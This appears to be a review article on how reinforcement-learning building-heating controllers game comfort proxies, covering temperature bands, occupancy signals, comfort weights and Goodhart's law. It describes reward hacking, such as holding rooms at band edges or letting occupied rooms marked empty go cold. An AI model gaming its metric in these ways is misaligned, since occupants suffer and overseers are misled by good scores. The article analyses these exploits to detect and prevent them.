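# Proxy metrics for occupant comfort and how building-control agents game them

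## What a building controller is told to optimise, and what counts as gaming

Building control is the engineering of running a building's heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) equipment. Much of the interest in it comes from the amount of energy buildings use. *Ten questions concerning reinforcement learning for building energy management* (Nagy, Henze and colleagues, 2023) puts buildings at about 40% of global energy use, and HVAC at more than 40% of an average building's consumption. Most buildings run on fixed rules, and the household thermostat is the simplest example. Researchers have long tried to improve on those rules with reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a controller, called an agent, to maximise a numerical reward by trial and error.

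An RL agent needs a number to optimise. A meter can measure energy use, but nothing measures occupants' comfort directly, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for comfort. Sometimes an agent can improve the proxy without making anybody more comfortable, which is called gaming. Distinguishing gaming from ordinary bad control takes some care.

### How a learning controller runs a building

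Engineers divide a building into zones, each a room or group of rooms that one controller can serve as a unit, usually with a single temperature sensor. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) takes as its reference case a four-storey college building in Burnaby, Canada, where one of ten air-handling units feeds seven zones (six classrooms and an office area). Each zone has a setpoint, the temperature that the equipment must reach or hold. One typical schedule in the review keeps the heating setpoint at 21 °C from 7 am to 10 pm and drops it to about 15.6 °C overnight. An ordinary feedback loop opens and closes valves and dampers until the sensor reads the setpoint. A common type of loop keeps a room's temperature variation under about 1.1 °C. These loops don't choose the setpoint or decide when to change it.

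RL agents often work at that upper level and choose the setpoints, though some drive the equipment directly. In both cases, the agent repeatedly receives an observation, picks an action and receives a reward. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated 192 m² house in Brussels, home to a family of five and heated through the floor by a heat pump. Every 15 minutes the agent receives 27 numbers, including the gap between the room temperature and the upper and lower comfort limits, the time, the agent's own last action, and forecasts of outdoor temperature and sunshine up to twelve hours ahead. It outputs one number between 0 and 1, which sets how hard the compressor works. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to maximise the sum of all future rewards, with distant ones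 counting somewhat less. The sum matters because buildings respond slowly, and heat that enters a floor before dawn may not improve comfort until breakfast.

Almost all of this learning happens in simulators. Liebeskind and colleagues trained each agent on 1.2 million steps, which at 15 minutes a step comes to about 34 years of heating. Nagy and colleagues describe training times of months or years as prohibitive for a real building, and an untrained agent would spend the early part of them trying out bad ideas on people with work to do. Engineers who ran live trials on the cooling plants of two commercial sites also trained their agent offline first, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the reason: exploring a live building is expensive and unsafe. A simple simulator can consist of little more than a heat balance for each zone,

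$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{out}-T}{R} + Q_{hvac} + Q_{people} + Q_{sun},$$

where $C$ is the zone's capacity to store heat, $R$ is the resistance of its walls to heat flow, and the $Q$ terms are heat from the equipment, from people and appliances, and from the sun. Many agents never leave this world. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of RL building-control studies had reached a real building.

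The simulator represents the family of five in Brussels only as a timetable and a quantity of heat, and does not simulate anyone feeling cold.

### The standard reward

In its usual form the reward at each step is minus the cost of energy, minus a weight times discomfort:

$$r_t = -\,c_t E_t - w\,D_t .$$

$E_t$ is the energy that the equipment uses during the step, $c_t$ is its price and $D_t$ is a discomfort score. The comfort weight $w$ sets how much energy a unit of discomfort is worth. For $D_t$ most designers take the number of degrees by which each zone strays outside a comfort band, a range of temperatures inside which the penalty is zero:

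$$D_t = \sum_{z}\big[\max(0,\,T_{low}-T_{z,t}) + \max(0,\,T_{z,t}-T_{up})\big].$$

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues present a reward of this shape as representative. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) applies it to eight zones with a band of 20 to 26 °C. The default reward in Sinergym, a simulation toolkit for training such agents, has the same structure, and *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) uses it in most of its experiments. With the 20 to 26 °C band, an hour at 19 °C adds one kelvin-hour of violation, while an hour at 20.1 °C adds none.

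The cost term measures what the owner pays. An electricity meter counts kilowatt-hours and the tariff converts them into money, so if the agent lowers the metered cost, the bill falls. The discomfort term doesn't measure occupants' comfort directly. It is calculated from the temperature at a wall thermometer and limits the designer chose.

ASHRAE (2022), the American engineering society whose Standard 55 is the usual reference on the subject, defines thermal comfort as "that condition of mind that expresses satisfaction with the thermal environment". An older ASHRAE handbook chapter, *Thermal Comfort* (2005), notes that this leaves open what "condition of mind" and "satisfaction" mean. Instruments cannot measure a condition of mind, but instruments and observers can record the circumstances that tend to produce it. ASHRAE (2023) lists six in the current edition of the standard: temperature,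 thermal radiation, humidity, air speed, activity and clothing. A thermostat measures only temperature. Because activity and clothing vary from person to person, the standard does not mandate any operating setpoints. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues nonetheless report that it recommends 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer, a small error that shows how a convenient number can replace the definition it was meant to serve.

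The standard includes a direct way to find out whether occupants are comfortable, which is to survey them. ASHRAE treats their answers as determining satisfaction and sets minimum response rates: above 35% when the survey goes to more than 45 people, and 80% when it goes to fewer than 20. An August 2026 addendum (ASHRAE, 2026) suggests also asking whether a person usually feels colder or hotter than others do. But a controller that acts every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day, and occupants won't answer a survey for each one. An RL designer needs a score that a computer can work out at every step, so the designer has to use a proxy, and every option has weaknesses. The temperature band is the easiest to compute. Predicted mean vote (PMV), a formula for the average thermal sensation of a large group, takes in more of the six factors. Overrides, the manual changes that occupants make to a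 controller's settings, come closer to asking people.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Gaming means improving a proxy in a way that leaves the intended goal no better or makes it worse. Machine learning researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. It is an example of an older idea, Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the usual wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In an ordinary office, the thermostat reading tracks comfort fairly well, partly because nobody has a reason to change the reading for its own sake. Once an agent is rewarded for the reading, it gets the same reward however it achieves that reading, even if its method does nothing for the people in the room.

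*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists the four mechanisms of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. A thermostat gives a rough example of each. In the regressional case, picking the policy with the best score partly picks lucky sensor error. In the extremal case, a relation between temperature and comfort that holds on normal days may fail on unusual ones. In the causal case, warming the sensor does not warm the person sitting six metres away. In the adversarial case, somebody who knows the rule may manipulate the measure for their own ends.

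Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under the true goal, and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total it can expect under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

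A proxy is hackable if it ranks two ways of behaving in the opposite order from the goal. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house where an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen are all equally worth cleaning. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though cleaning those two rooms is worth more.

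Unhackable proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose among all policies, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does, or when one of the two is constant. The simplest version of the argument assumes that the goal and an unhackable proxy agree on a best policy and a worst one, and that the agent can play the best with some probability and the worst otherwise. Any third policy then matches one such mixture on the goal and one on the proxy. If those two mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat the third policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, making the proxy hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same, so the goal and the proxy rank all policies identically.

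Practically every comfort score is therefore hackable, since none reproduces the full ranking of what occupants would want. But Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built proxies in nine settings and got reward hacking in five.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a narrower definition. It starts from a base policy, meaning an existing way of behaving, and calls a reward a proxy only if it correlates with the true goal under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy achieves less of the true goal than the base policy did. In a building, the natural base policy is the old thermostat schedule, so the definition is easy to apply by checking whether occupants are worse off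 than before the agent was installed. The definition is also lenient, because an agent that raises its comfort score without changing how occupants fare has not hacked the reward, even though it has gamed the metric under the wider definition.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines very strong optimisation of a proxy that differs from the goal by some error. Further optimisation stays useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, it becomes useless and then harmful. Comfort seems prone to the harmful case because a room can only be so comfortable, while a sensor in direct sunlight can be very wrong, though nobody seems to have checked this on building data. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds that an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can still do better than present practice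 with a suitable proxy. One way to limit a building controller is to let it move a setpoint only between 20 and 26 °C.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification of faulty rewards by Pan and colleagues that fits buildings well. In misweighting, the reward includes the right terms but weights them wrongly, for example by giving comfort too little weight. An ontological error replaces the intended quantity with a different one, such as satisfaction with air temperature. A scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time, such as when one sensor is used for a whole floor.

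### Three things that look like gaming

Suppose the heating bill drops after an agent takes over, and the occupants are cold. Has the agent gamed its reward? Quite possibly not.

A house may be cold because the designer gave comfort a low weight. Liebeskind and colleagues trained two kinds of RL agent at twelve different comfort weights and compared them with model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the building. All three produced nearly the same curve of energy use against comfort violation, and the weight determined the point on the curve. In a genuine trade-off like this, the discomfort score gets worse as the rooms do. *PIRS* (2026), a paper on rewards that use PMV, warns that poorly designed rewards can inadvertently sacrifice comfort for energy savings. But if the penalty recorded the lost comfort, the mistake is in the weight, and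 the agent did not game the metric.

Suppose the designer's real goal is to maximise $-cE - wD^*$, where $D^*$ is the discomfort that people actually feel, in the same units as the score $D$. Compared with the old controller, an agent saves an amount $s$ on energy and lowers the score by $d$, while felt discomfort rises by $h$. The reward goes up by $s + wd$, and the goal changes by $s - wh$. The agent has gamed the reward if $s + wd$ is positive but $s - wh$ is zero or negative, which means $h \ge s/w$. For example, at a weight of €2 per kelvin-hour, an agent that saves €6 a day with an unchanged score has gamed its reward if felt discomfort rises by the equivalent of at least three kelvin-hours a day. Below that, the agent still improves the designer's goal, though the occupants might weight discomfort differently.

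Poor comfort may also result from bad training rather than gaming. RL often settles on mediocre policies, and Nagy and colleagues expect an RL agent to break comfort limits now and then, because those limits enter its training only as penalties in the reward. Unlike a gaming agent, a badly trained one scores poorly on its own reward, so the useful comparison is with a competent controller, such as MPC or a well-tuned set of rules, scored on the same reward. However, an agent can game a reward without being optimal at it, and Skalse and colleagues note that some known examples of reward hacking were not optimal under the proxy.

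The last possible source of gaming is the simulator. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. The equivalent in a building might be a modelling error that creates free heat whenever a valve switches quickly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) counts exploiting such bugs as reward hacking, alongside exploiting flawed reward signals, and calls the boundary between the two necessarily fuzzy. The distinction is still useful for buildings because engineers repair a simulator bug by fixing the physics and a flawed reward by changing the reward. An exploit that depends on faulty physics should vanish when the same policy runs in a second, sounder simulator or in a real building, while a flaw in the comfort score will remain wherever that score is used. As a precaution of this kind, Liebeskind and colleagues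 trained agents on a fast copy of the Brussels house and evaluated them on the original, after checking that the two agreed to within 0.054 °C and 0.13% of energy use.

### A test, and four grades of evidence

This suggests that evaluators can test for gaming by stating the intended goal, finding a measure of it that is not part of the reward, and checking whether that measure moves with the proxy as the agent improves.

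Most of the difficulty lies in the middle step. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built automatic detectors on the same principle, one of which flags sharp drops in the correlation between proxy reward and true objective. On episodes that experts had labelled, 78.4% of the detectors' alarms were correct, and they caught 81.7% of the hacking. But the tests used video games, simulated robots and small artificial worlds, for which a panel of experts had agreed on the true objective beforehand. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) goes further and builds the gap between proxy and goal into its toy world so that it can be measured exactly. Both studies had a true objective defined in advance, which an office does not have.

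For an office, the obvious outside measure of comfort is a satisfaction survey. If an agent cuts recorded violations from 40 kelvin-hours a month to 5 and the share of satisfied occupants also rises, the proxy is tracking comfort. If that share stays flat or falls, gaming becomes a plausible explanation, to be weighed against a change of season or tenants. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that trials which run one controller after another generally have this problem, because weather and occupancy change between runs. A count of hours inside the comfort band, taken from the same thermostat that feeds the reward, is not an outside measure because it only restates the proxy in other units.

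The evidence for gaming varies widely in strength, so this report sorts claims under four labels. *Seen in an occupied building* means that a controller running a building with people in it improved its score while a separate measure of comfort stayed flat or got worse. *Seen in simulation* means that a trained agent did the same in a simulator, where the separate measure can only be another formula because there are no occupants to ask. *Shown by calculation* means that a calculation from the reward identifies a way of running the building that scores higher but serves the occupants no better, whether or not any agent has found it. *Conjectured* means that someone has described a plausible way to game the metric, but nobody has yet supported it with a calculation or a test in a building or simulator.

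Two searches of the preprint literature in late 2026, for reward hacking in building control, found no reported case of an agent gaming comfort in an occupied building. The searches did not cover news reports or the trade press, and a case could well exist under another name, since a facilities manager would be more likely to log a comfort complaint than specification gaming. Few agents run in real buildings, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that gaming does not happen. An agent that games a comfort score also scores well on it, so a trial that reports only energy and temperature would not reveal the problem.

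## Temperature bands and hours outside them

The temperature band is the commonest proxy for comfort. Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues (2024), in *Sinergym*, give the default reward of that simulation toolkit as

$$r_t = -\omega\lambda_P P_t - (1-\omega)\lambda_T\big(|T_t-T_{up}| + |T_t-T_{low}|\big).$$

$P_t$ is the power the equipment draws, $T_t$ is the indoor temperature, $\omega$ is the weight on energy, and the two $\lambda$ terms scale watts and degrees to comparable sizes. According to a note beside the formula, the comfort penalty is zero while $T_t$ is within range. Without that note, the absolute values would give a penalty of six units at 23 °C for the band of 20 to 26 °C in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*. The intended penalty outside the band is the distance to the nearest limit, which is $20-T_t$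 below 20 °C and $T_t-26$ above 26 °C.

Liebeskind and colleagues score a whole day or season by adding up the penalty over all steps and multiplying by the step length in hours, which gives a total in kelvin-hours. One degree outside the band for one 15-minute step adds 0.25 kelvin-hours.

A winter room held at 20.0 °C all day scores zero on this scale, as does a room held at 23 °C. Ten hours at 19 °C and one hour at 10 °C both score ten kelvin-hours, although few people would call them equally bad. Designers who want deep violations to count for more can choose a steeper penalty, such as the exponential one Sinergym offers.

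Many studies report a cruder figure, the share of time the temperature is outside the band, regardless of how far. By that measure, the hour at 10 °C is ten times better than the ten hours at 19 °C. Campoy-Nieves and colleagues noticed that the figure was unreliable in their own results, and remarked that a long, slight excursion is often preferable to a short, severe one. Calculation shows that if only hours count, a controller has no reason to limit how far the temperature strays once it is outside the band.

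Results from the multi-zone paper suggest that a count of hours can hide how far temperatures stray outside the band. Its energy-saving agent left at least one zone outside the band for 37.8% of the year, compared with 46.6% for the rule-based controller. But the most crowded of the eight rooms accumulated 10,713 kelvin-hours. Even if that room was out of range for the full 37.8% of the year, it must have averaged more than three degrees beyond the limit during that time. The agent's reward penalized those degrees, so this wasn't gaming, but the percentage makes the result look better than it was.

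### Holding the cheap edge

A room in steady conditions loses heat in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. When it is 5 °C outside, holding the room at 20 °C instead of 23 °C reduces that difference from 18 degrees to 15 and cuts heat loss by a sixth. The band penalty is zero at both temperatures, so at any positive energy price the best-scoring policy keeps the room near the lower limit in the heating season and near the upper limit in the cooling season.

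In simulation, trained agents do move towards the edge of the allowed temperature band. Campoy-Nieves and colleagues compared three learning algorithms with a fixed-setpoint controller in a simulated data centre with an allowed range of 16 to 27 °C. The agents let temperatures run closer to the limits and used 15 to 18% less energy in several months of the year. In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, an agent in a similar building also ran nearer the upper limit than the rule-based controller did, apparently trading a higher risk of violations for energy savings. But data centres house servers, and the band in the second study protects equipment. The effect of this behaviour on people has not been observed.

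If people are present and are as happy at 20 °C as at 23 °C, holding the temperature at the edge of the band is the saving the designer hoped for, not gaming. Setting a band means accepting any temperature inside it, but bands are often too wide to justify that. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Seppänen and others that timed people doing common office tasks. Performance rose with temperature up to 21 or 22 °C and fell above 23 or 24 °C, so a band of 20 to 26 °C extends past the best range on both sides. Speed at office tasks isn't comfort, but it is a separate measure that gets worse at the edges while the penalty stays at zero. That is enough to count edge-holding in wide bands as gaming shown by calculation, though the loss at 20 °C is probably small and may matter less than the energy saved.

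A room can sit at the edge of its temperature band without the agent holding it there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an agent in an occupied house near Madrid from 24 March to 5 April 2026. The occupants chose the comfort ranges, with a band of one degree either side of the setpoint. Rooms often sat at or above the upper limit, but the heating valves were shut at those times and the spring sun was warming the rooms. An agent trying to save on heating would have held them at the lower limit. The trial judged comfort by the band alone, so it couldn't have detected discomfort within it.

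A narrow band like the one in Madrid limits the agent's drift to one degree from the temperature the occupants asked for. Another option is to remove the flat stretch. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a controller for an air-handling unit whose reward penalises the squared distance from 22 °C. The penalty grows with every step away from the target, but it doesn't quite stop the drift. If each degree below 22 °C saves an amount $a$ and the penalty is $b(22-T)^2$, the agent's best temperature is $a/2b$ degrees below 22 °C.

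Fixed bands can also err in the opposite direction. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* simulates an office with a comfort band of 23 to 26 °C from June to September and 20 to 23.5 °C for the rest of the year. A room at 24.5 °C counts as comfortable on 30 September and as 1 °C too warm on 1 October. The best-performing agent in that building adapted poorly to the change. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues mention a more gradual alternative, an adaptive band centred on the temperature people are expected to find neutral, which shifts with the weather outdoors.

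### What an air thermometer misses

People exchange heat with the air and, by radiation, with the surfaces around them. In fairly still air the two matter about equally, so engineers often use operative temperature, which is roughly the average of the air temperature and the mean radiant temperature of the surrounding surfaces. For someone beside a large, cold window, the air might be at 21 °C and the mean radiant temperature at 15 °C. The operative temperature is then about 18 °C, but the band penalty is zero because it is calculated from the air temperature alone.

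An agent could exploit this on winter mornings. Warm air raises a thermometer to 21 °C quickly, while the walls may take hours to follow. If an agent lets the building cool overnight and blows in hot air shortly before people arrive, the sensor can read 21 °C while the walls are still at 16 °C, which gives an operative temperature of about 18.5 °C. Starting earlier would warm the walls too, but it would use more energy for the same comfort score. This exploit is based on a calculation, and it would be easy to check for in simulation. The agents in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* already receive the mean radiant temperature and a predicted percentage of dissatisfied people as inputs, but their reward uses neither. A researcher could plot both against the reward during training.

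Draughts are a more speculative case. Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues leave them out of the comfort penalty until buildings have more sensors. Their simulator, Google's open-source sbsim, models offices in which hot water warms the air as it enters each zone. They found that when energy cost and carbon together carry too much weight, for example 60% or more, the agent may turn down the water temperature. The boxes that feed the zones then push through more air to compensate. The temperature readings stay within the band, but more air moves past the people at their desks. They object to this because the fans use more electricity, and they did not measure draughts. Part of the mechanism has appeared in simulation, but the comfort exploit itself is conjecture.

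An agent that controls several heaters in one zone might similarly learn to favour the heater nearest the thermostat. This too is conjecture, and sbsim is poorly suited to testing it because its comfort penalty uses the mean air temperature of the whole zone, not a reading from one sensor. An agent trained in sbsim could still fail once installed, even if it hasn't learned to exploit the sensor's position. If afternoon sun falls on the sensor, the agent will stop heating the room while its occupants are cold, and it will still receive an excellent score.

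### Rooms marked as empty

Heating an empty room is usually a waste, so many reward functions drop the comfort penalty when nobody is there. In sbsim, Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues treat comfort in an unoccupied zone as undefined and set the loss to zero at any temperature. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) multiplies its discomfort term by one when the building is occupied and by zero when it is empty. In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Boitel and Zhang (2026) let temperatures drift without penalty during periods of low occupancy, when some people may still be in the building.

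Liebeskind and colleagues widen the band when the house is empty instead of removing it. Their limits lie 0.5 to 3 K either side of 22.5 °C when the house is occupied and 3 to 10 K either side when it isn't, with the exact widths drawn at random for each run. The lower limit in an empty house can therefore be anywhere from 12.5 to 19.5 °C, and the penalty begins below it.

When the occupancy signal is right, letting the temperature drift saves energy and harms nobody, as intended. The exploit depends on the signal being wrong. Sbsim's original data had no occupancy measurements, so its designers substituted a random model in which workers arrive and leave within set windows on workdays. The model assumes every zone is empty at weekends and on holidays, so the reward treats a room as empty even if someone comes in on a Saturday. A motion sensor can also miss a person who sits still. In both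 cases, letting the room go cold scores higher than heating it, so the exploit is shown by calculation. Any agent that responds to the signal will let the room go cold.

With a real occupancy sensor, an agent could also lower its penalty by keeping a room cold until people leave. If the lower limit is 20 °C, a room at 17 °C with one person in it adds three kelvin-hours to the penalty every hour. If the person gives up and works elsewhere, the room adds nothing. Whether an agent would ever learn to do this is conjecture. An agent trained offline couldn't learn it, because simulated occupants don't walk out of cold rooms.

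### A day when comfort took care of itself

*Quantifying the Energy Floor* (Li and Zhang, 2026) illustrates how little a perfect band score can mean. Li and Zhang used sbsim's model of a two-storey office in Mountain View, California, with 126 zones. Every five minutes, the agent sets the temperatures of the air leaving the central air handler and of the boiler's hot water. The test day was 6 July 2023, when the outdoor temperature stayed between 15 and 20 °C.

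| Controller | Cost for the day | Comfort violations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | $41.27 | 0% |
| Standard RL agent | $37.18 | 0% |
| RL agent trained without the schedule's data | $35.57 | 0% |
| Lowest settings at every step | $35.51 | 0% |

The cheapest controller in the table does no learning and always picks the lowest available setting for both temperatures. Li and Zhang call its cost the energy floor, the least that the building can cost given what the agent can control. Nearly all of it, $35.44, pays for electricity for equipment such as fans and pumps, which the agent cannot switch off. The standard agent cost more than the floor mainly because its training data began with 1,440 steps from the fixed schedule, which heats the water to 77 °C during working hours. Without those steps, the agent came within six cents of the floor.

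The policy got a perfect comfort score without gaming the metric, even though it ignored comfort. Sunlight and heat stored in the building kept the rooms within the occupied-hours band of about 21 to 24 °C, which is close to the range in which office workers perform best. The fixed schedule was heating water unnecessarily. Compared with that schedule, the lowest settings cut the day's cost by 14%, with no loss of comfort that the simulator could measure.

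Results from this day cannot show that any agent learned to keep people comfortable. If the comfort penalty is zero whatever the agent does, the reward depends only on energy cost and carbon, and the comfort weight has no effect. Li and Zhang tried seven variations on the standard agent, including a cut in the comfort weight from 0.2 to 0.05, and all the costs were between $37.18 and $37.42. The zero violations reflect July weather in Mountain View. Li and Zhang expect comfort to start to matter when the setpoint is more than 15 to 20 K above the outdoor temperature, so a cold winter would test whether an agent can maintain it.

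In another sbsim study, *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues trained two agents on a fortnight that also began on 6 July. The agents' total rewards, which combine comfort and energy, were −119.2 and −115.2, against −167.5 for the fixed schedule. Given what Li and Zhang found, most of the July gain probably came from energy. The agents also beat the schedule in tests running into November, when comfort may have mattered more. But a single constant setting, made by averaging one agent's actions over a week, did too, so the schedule was evidently easy to beat.

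Li and Zhang also found a setting that shortens the planning horizon of sbsim's agents. RL agents multiply future rewards by a discount factor at each step, here 0.99. The simulator applied a second factor of 0.9, and the product, 0.891, gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-0.891)\approx 9$ steps, or 46 minutes, instead of the intended 8.3 hours. Discomfort two hours away then carries about 6% of the weight of discomfort now, compared with 79% at a factor of 0.99. This leaves the agent little incentive to preheat a building before people arrive.

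Removing the extra factor barely changed the cost under the default weights. When Li and Zhang also doubled the comfort weight to 0.4, the agent preheated aggressively and the cost rose to $38.49. The standard agent already had no violations, so the extra heat could not improve comfort as measured by the band. The short horizon would do more harm in a cold winter. With no penalty over the weekend, the agent would let the building cool and then start heating too late for Monday morning. This would be bad planning rather than gaming, because the reward would still penalize the cold offices.

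Li and Zhang recommend that researchers always report the score of the lowest-settings policy, which takes almost no computation. A newer competition built on sbsim, described in *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026), partly follows this advice by supplying a reference policy that leaves the whole plant off. It also enforces minimum ventilation and tests each entry for 30 days in five climates new to it. The penalty keeps growing as temperatures move further outside the band, "so abandoning comfort is never free". The comfort score still depends on occupancy, however. In one full run examined in the paper, 95 of the 8,640 steps earned a perfect reward, and in all 95 the building was empty and the plant idle.

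### A proof that covers the band

A designer might hope for a guarantee that rooms never leave the band at all. The multi-zone paper offers one for its simulated houses in Morocco. The idea is to record a long run of the controller and show that any situation close to a recorded one must lead to temperatures close to the recorded outcome. This works if neither the building nor the controller reacts too sharply to small changes. A Lipschitz constant measures that sharpness, as an upper limit on how much an output can change per unit of change in an input. Multiplying each constant by the largest gap between neighbouring points in the data, and adding up the results, gives a safety buffer:

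$$r = L_z\varepsilon_z + L_{\bar z}\varepsilon_{\bar z} + L_uL_\theta\varepsilon_x + L_w\varepsilon_w = 0.997\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

The terms cover, in order, the room temperatures (0.372 °C), other variables such as weather and occupancy (0.277 °C), the controller's reactions (0.332 °C) and outside disturbances (0.016 °C). If every recorded temperature stays at least $r$ inside the limits, no nearby situation can push a room outside them. Half the width of the band is 3 °C, and subtracting the four terms leaves the advertised margin of 2.003 °C.

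The proof is weaker than it looks. The constants for the building are the largest ratios found in simulated data, so the true ones may be larger. The theorem also requires the recorded temperatures to lie between about 21 and 25 °C, but the evidence offered shows only that they stayed between 20 and 26 °C. The certified controller is a version retrained with 99% of the weight on comfort, and the paper gives no energy figure for it. The paper's 27.6% energy saving comes from a different agent, and its 67% cut in violations comes from an earlier version of the certified controller, which still had at least one zone outside the band 15.4% of the time.

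Even if somebody repaired all of this, the theorem would guarantee only eight air temperatures. The person by the cold window, at an operative temperature of 18 °C, would still be inside the proof's safe set. The theorem also leaves out humidity and air speed, because the houses lack the sensors that a richer comfort formula would need. The certificate does help with one exploit. The buffer keeps recorded temperatures about a degree away from either limit, so a certified controller cannot save energy by holding the temperature at the edge of the band.

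### Why designers keep using bands

Despite these problems, bands are still used for good reasons. The penalty needs no new hardware, because nearly every heated building already has a thermostat, and it requires no guesses about what people are wearing. Anyone with the temperature log can recompute the score. A tenant who reads "between 20 and 26 °C" knows what the landlord has promised and can check it with a cheap thermometer.

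Mistakes in a band are also fairly easy to catch. The comfort formula that Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues give for sbsim scores a zone below its heating setpoint as a fraction minus one, and the fraction is zero when the zone is empty. A cold, empty room therefore gets the maximum penalty, although their stated rule is that it should get none. A reader can find this error by substituting one number, but a similar error would be harder to find in a formula with six inputs, several of them estimated.

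Most of the exploits have simple fixes. Designers can narrow the band to discourage agents from holding the temperature at its edge, widen it for empty rooms instead of removing it, and put a radiant sensor near the coldest window. If an agent still holds an office at 20.0 °C all winter, the people working there can read the thermostat and ask for a higher temperature.

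## The price put on discomfort

The comfort weight in the reward determines how many kilowatt-hours the agent will use to avoid one kelvin-hour of discomfort. If the weight is low enough, the agent maximizes its reward by switching the heating off.

*Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017) is one of the few papers to give the exchange rate between comfort and power in units that a householder would recognise. Its agent loses one point at each step when the occupant is more than a degree from 24 °C, and one point for every 30,000 W of power, so a 1% improvement in comfort is worth 300 W.

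More often the rate is hidden in scaling constants. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* mostly uses a weight of $\omega = 0.5$, which it describes as seeking a complete balance between comfort and power. In that reward, one degree outside the band is worth $(1-\omega)\lambda_T/\omega\lambda_P$ watts. At $\omega = 0.5$ this reduces to $\lambda_T/\lambda_P$, the ratio of two constants that are also design choices. Doubling $\lambda_T$ would double the number of watts a degree is worth without changing the weight.

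### How designers choose the weight

Researchers mostly choose the weight on discomfort by trial and error. Togashi's 2025 review of reward functions for HVAC control covered 79 studies and, as Liebeskind and colleagues report, found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. According to *PIRS*, the review also concluded that most of these rewards were specific to one problem and rarely transferred to other climates or building types. *PIRS* calls reward design largely ad hoc. It weights energy at 0.60 and comfort and the electricity grid at 0.20 each, without deriving these figures.

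Trial and error is a reasonable way to tune a controller, but the resulting weight records what one designer found acceptable in one building. In *Designing a generalised reward for Building Energy Management Reinforcement Learning agents*, Mulero Martínez, Arregi Goikolea and colleagues define the weight as the price the user is willing to pay for comfort, but later leave the choice of weight to the researcher who trains the agent. Their example is a hospital, where comfort should come before the electricity price. A researcher can probably guess that, but would find it harder to guess what a particular family would pay for another degree.

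The same weight can also produce different amounts of comfort in different places. In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, Yu, Schreck and colleagues (2025) trained agents for five simulated cities with 10% of the weight on energy and 90% on comfort. They then rescored the same agents with more weight on energy to find the point at which the default controller would have done better. That point was about 50% in London and New York, and higher in Beijing, Hong Kong and Singapore. Part of the difference comes from the default controllers, though. Singapore's has a cooling setpoint of 380 K, or 107 °C, so the agent there was compared with a building that effectively had no air conditioning.

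Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, let the weight change with the weather. In winter, comfort's share of the reward is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(|T_{out}-T_{ref}|-17.5)}}.$$

With a daytime reference of 22.5 °C, comfort gets 99% of the weight when it is freezing outside, 50% at 5 °C and less than 1% at 10 °C. People still want heating at 10 °C, and the agent still has an incentive to provide it because the energy term also turns negative when the room is too cold. Comfort therefore enters the reward twice. For summer, Wang and colleagues reverse the sign of the exponent to make comfort count for more as the weather gets hotter, but the weight rises only until the outdoor temperature reaches the reference, then falls back to 50% at 40 °C.

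### A house with the heating off

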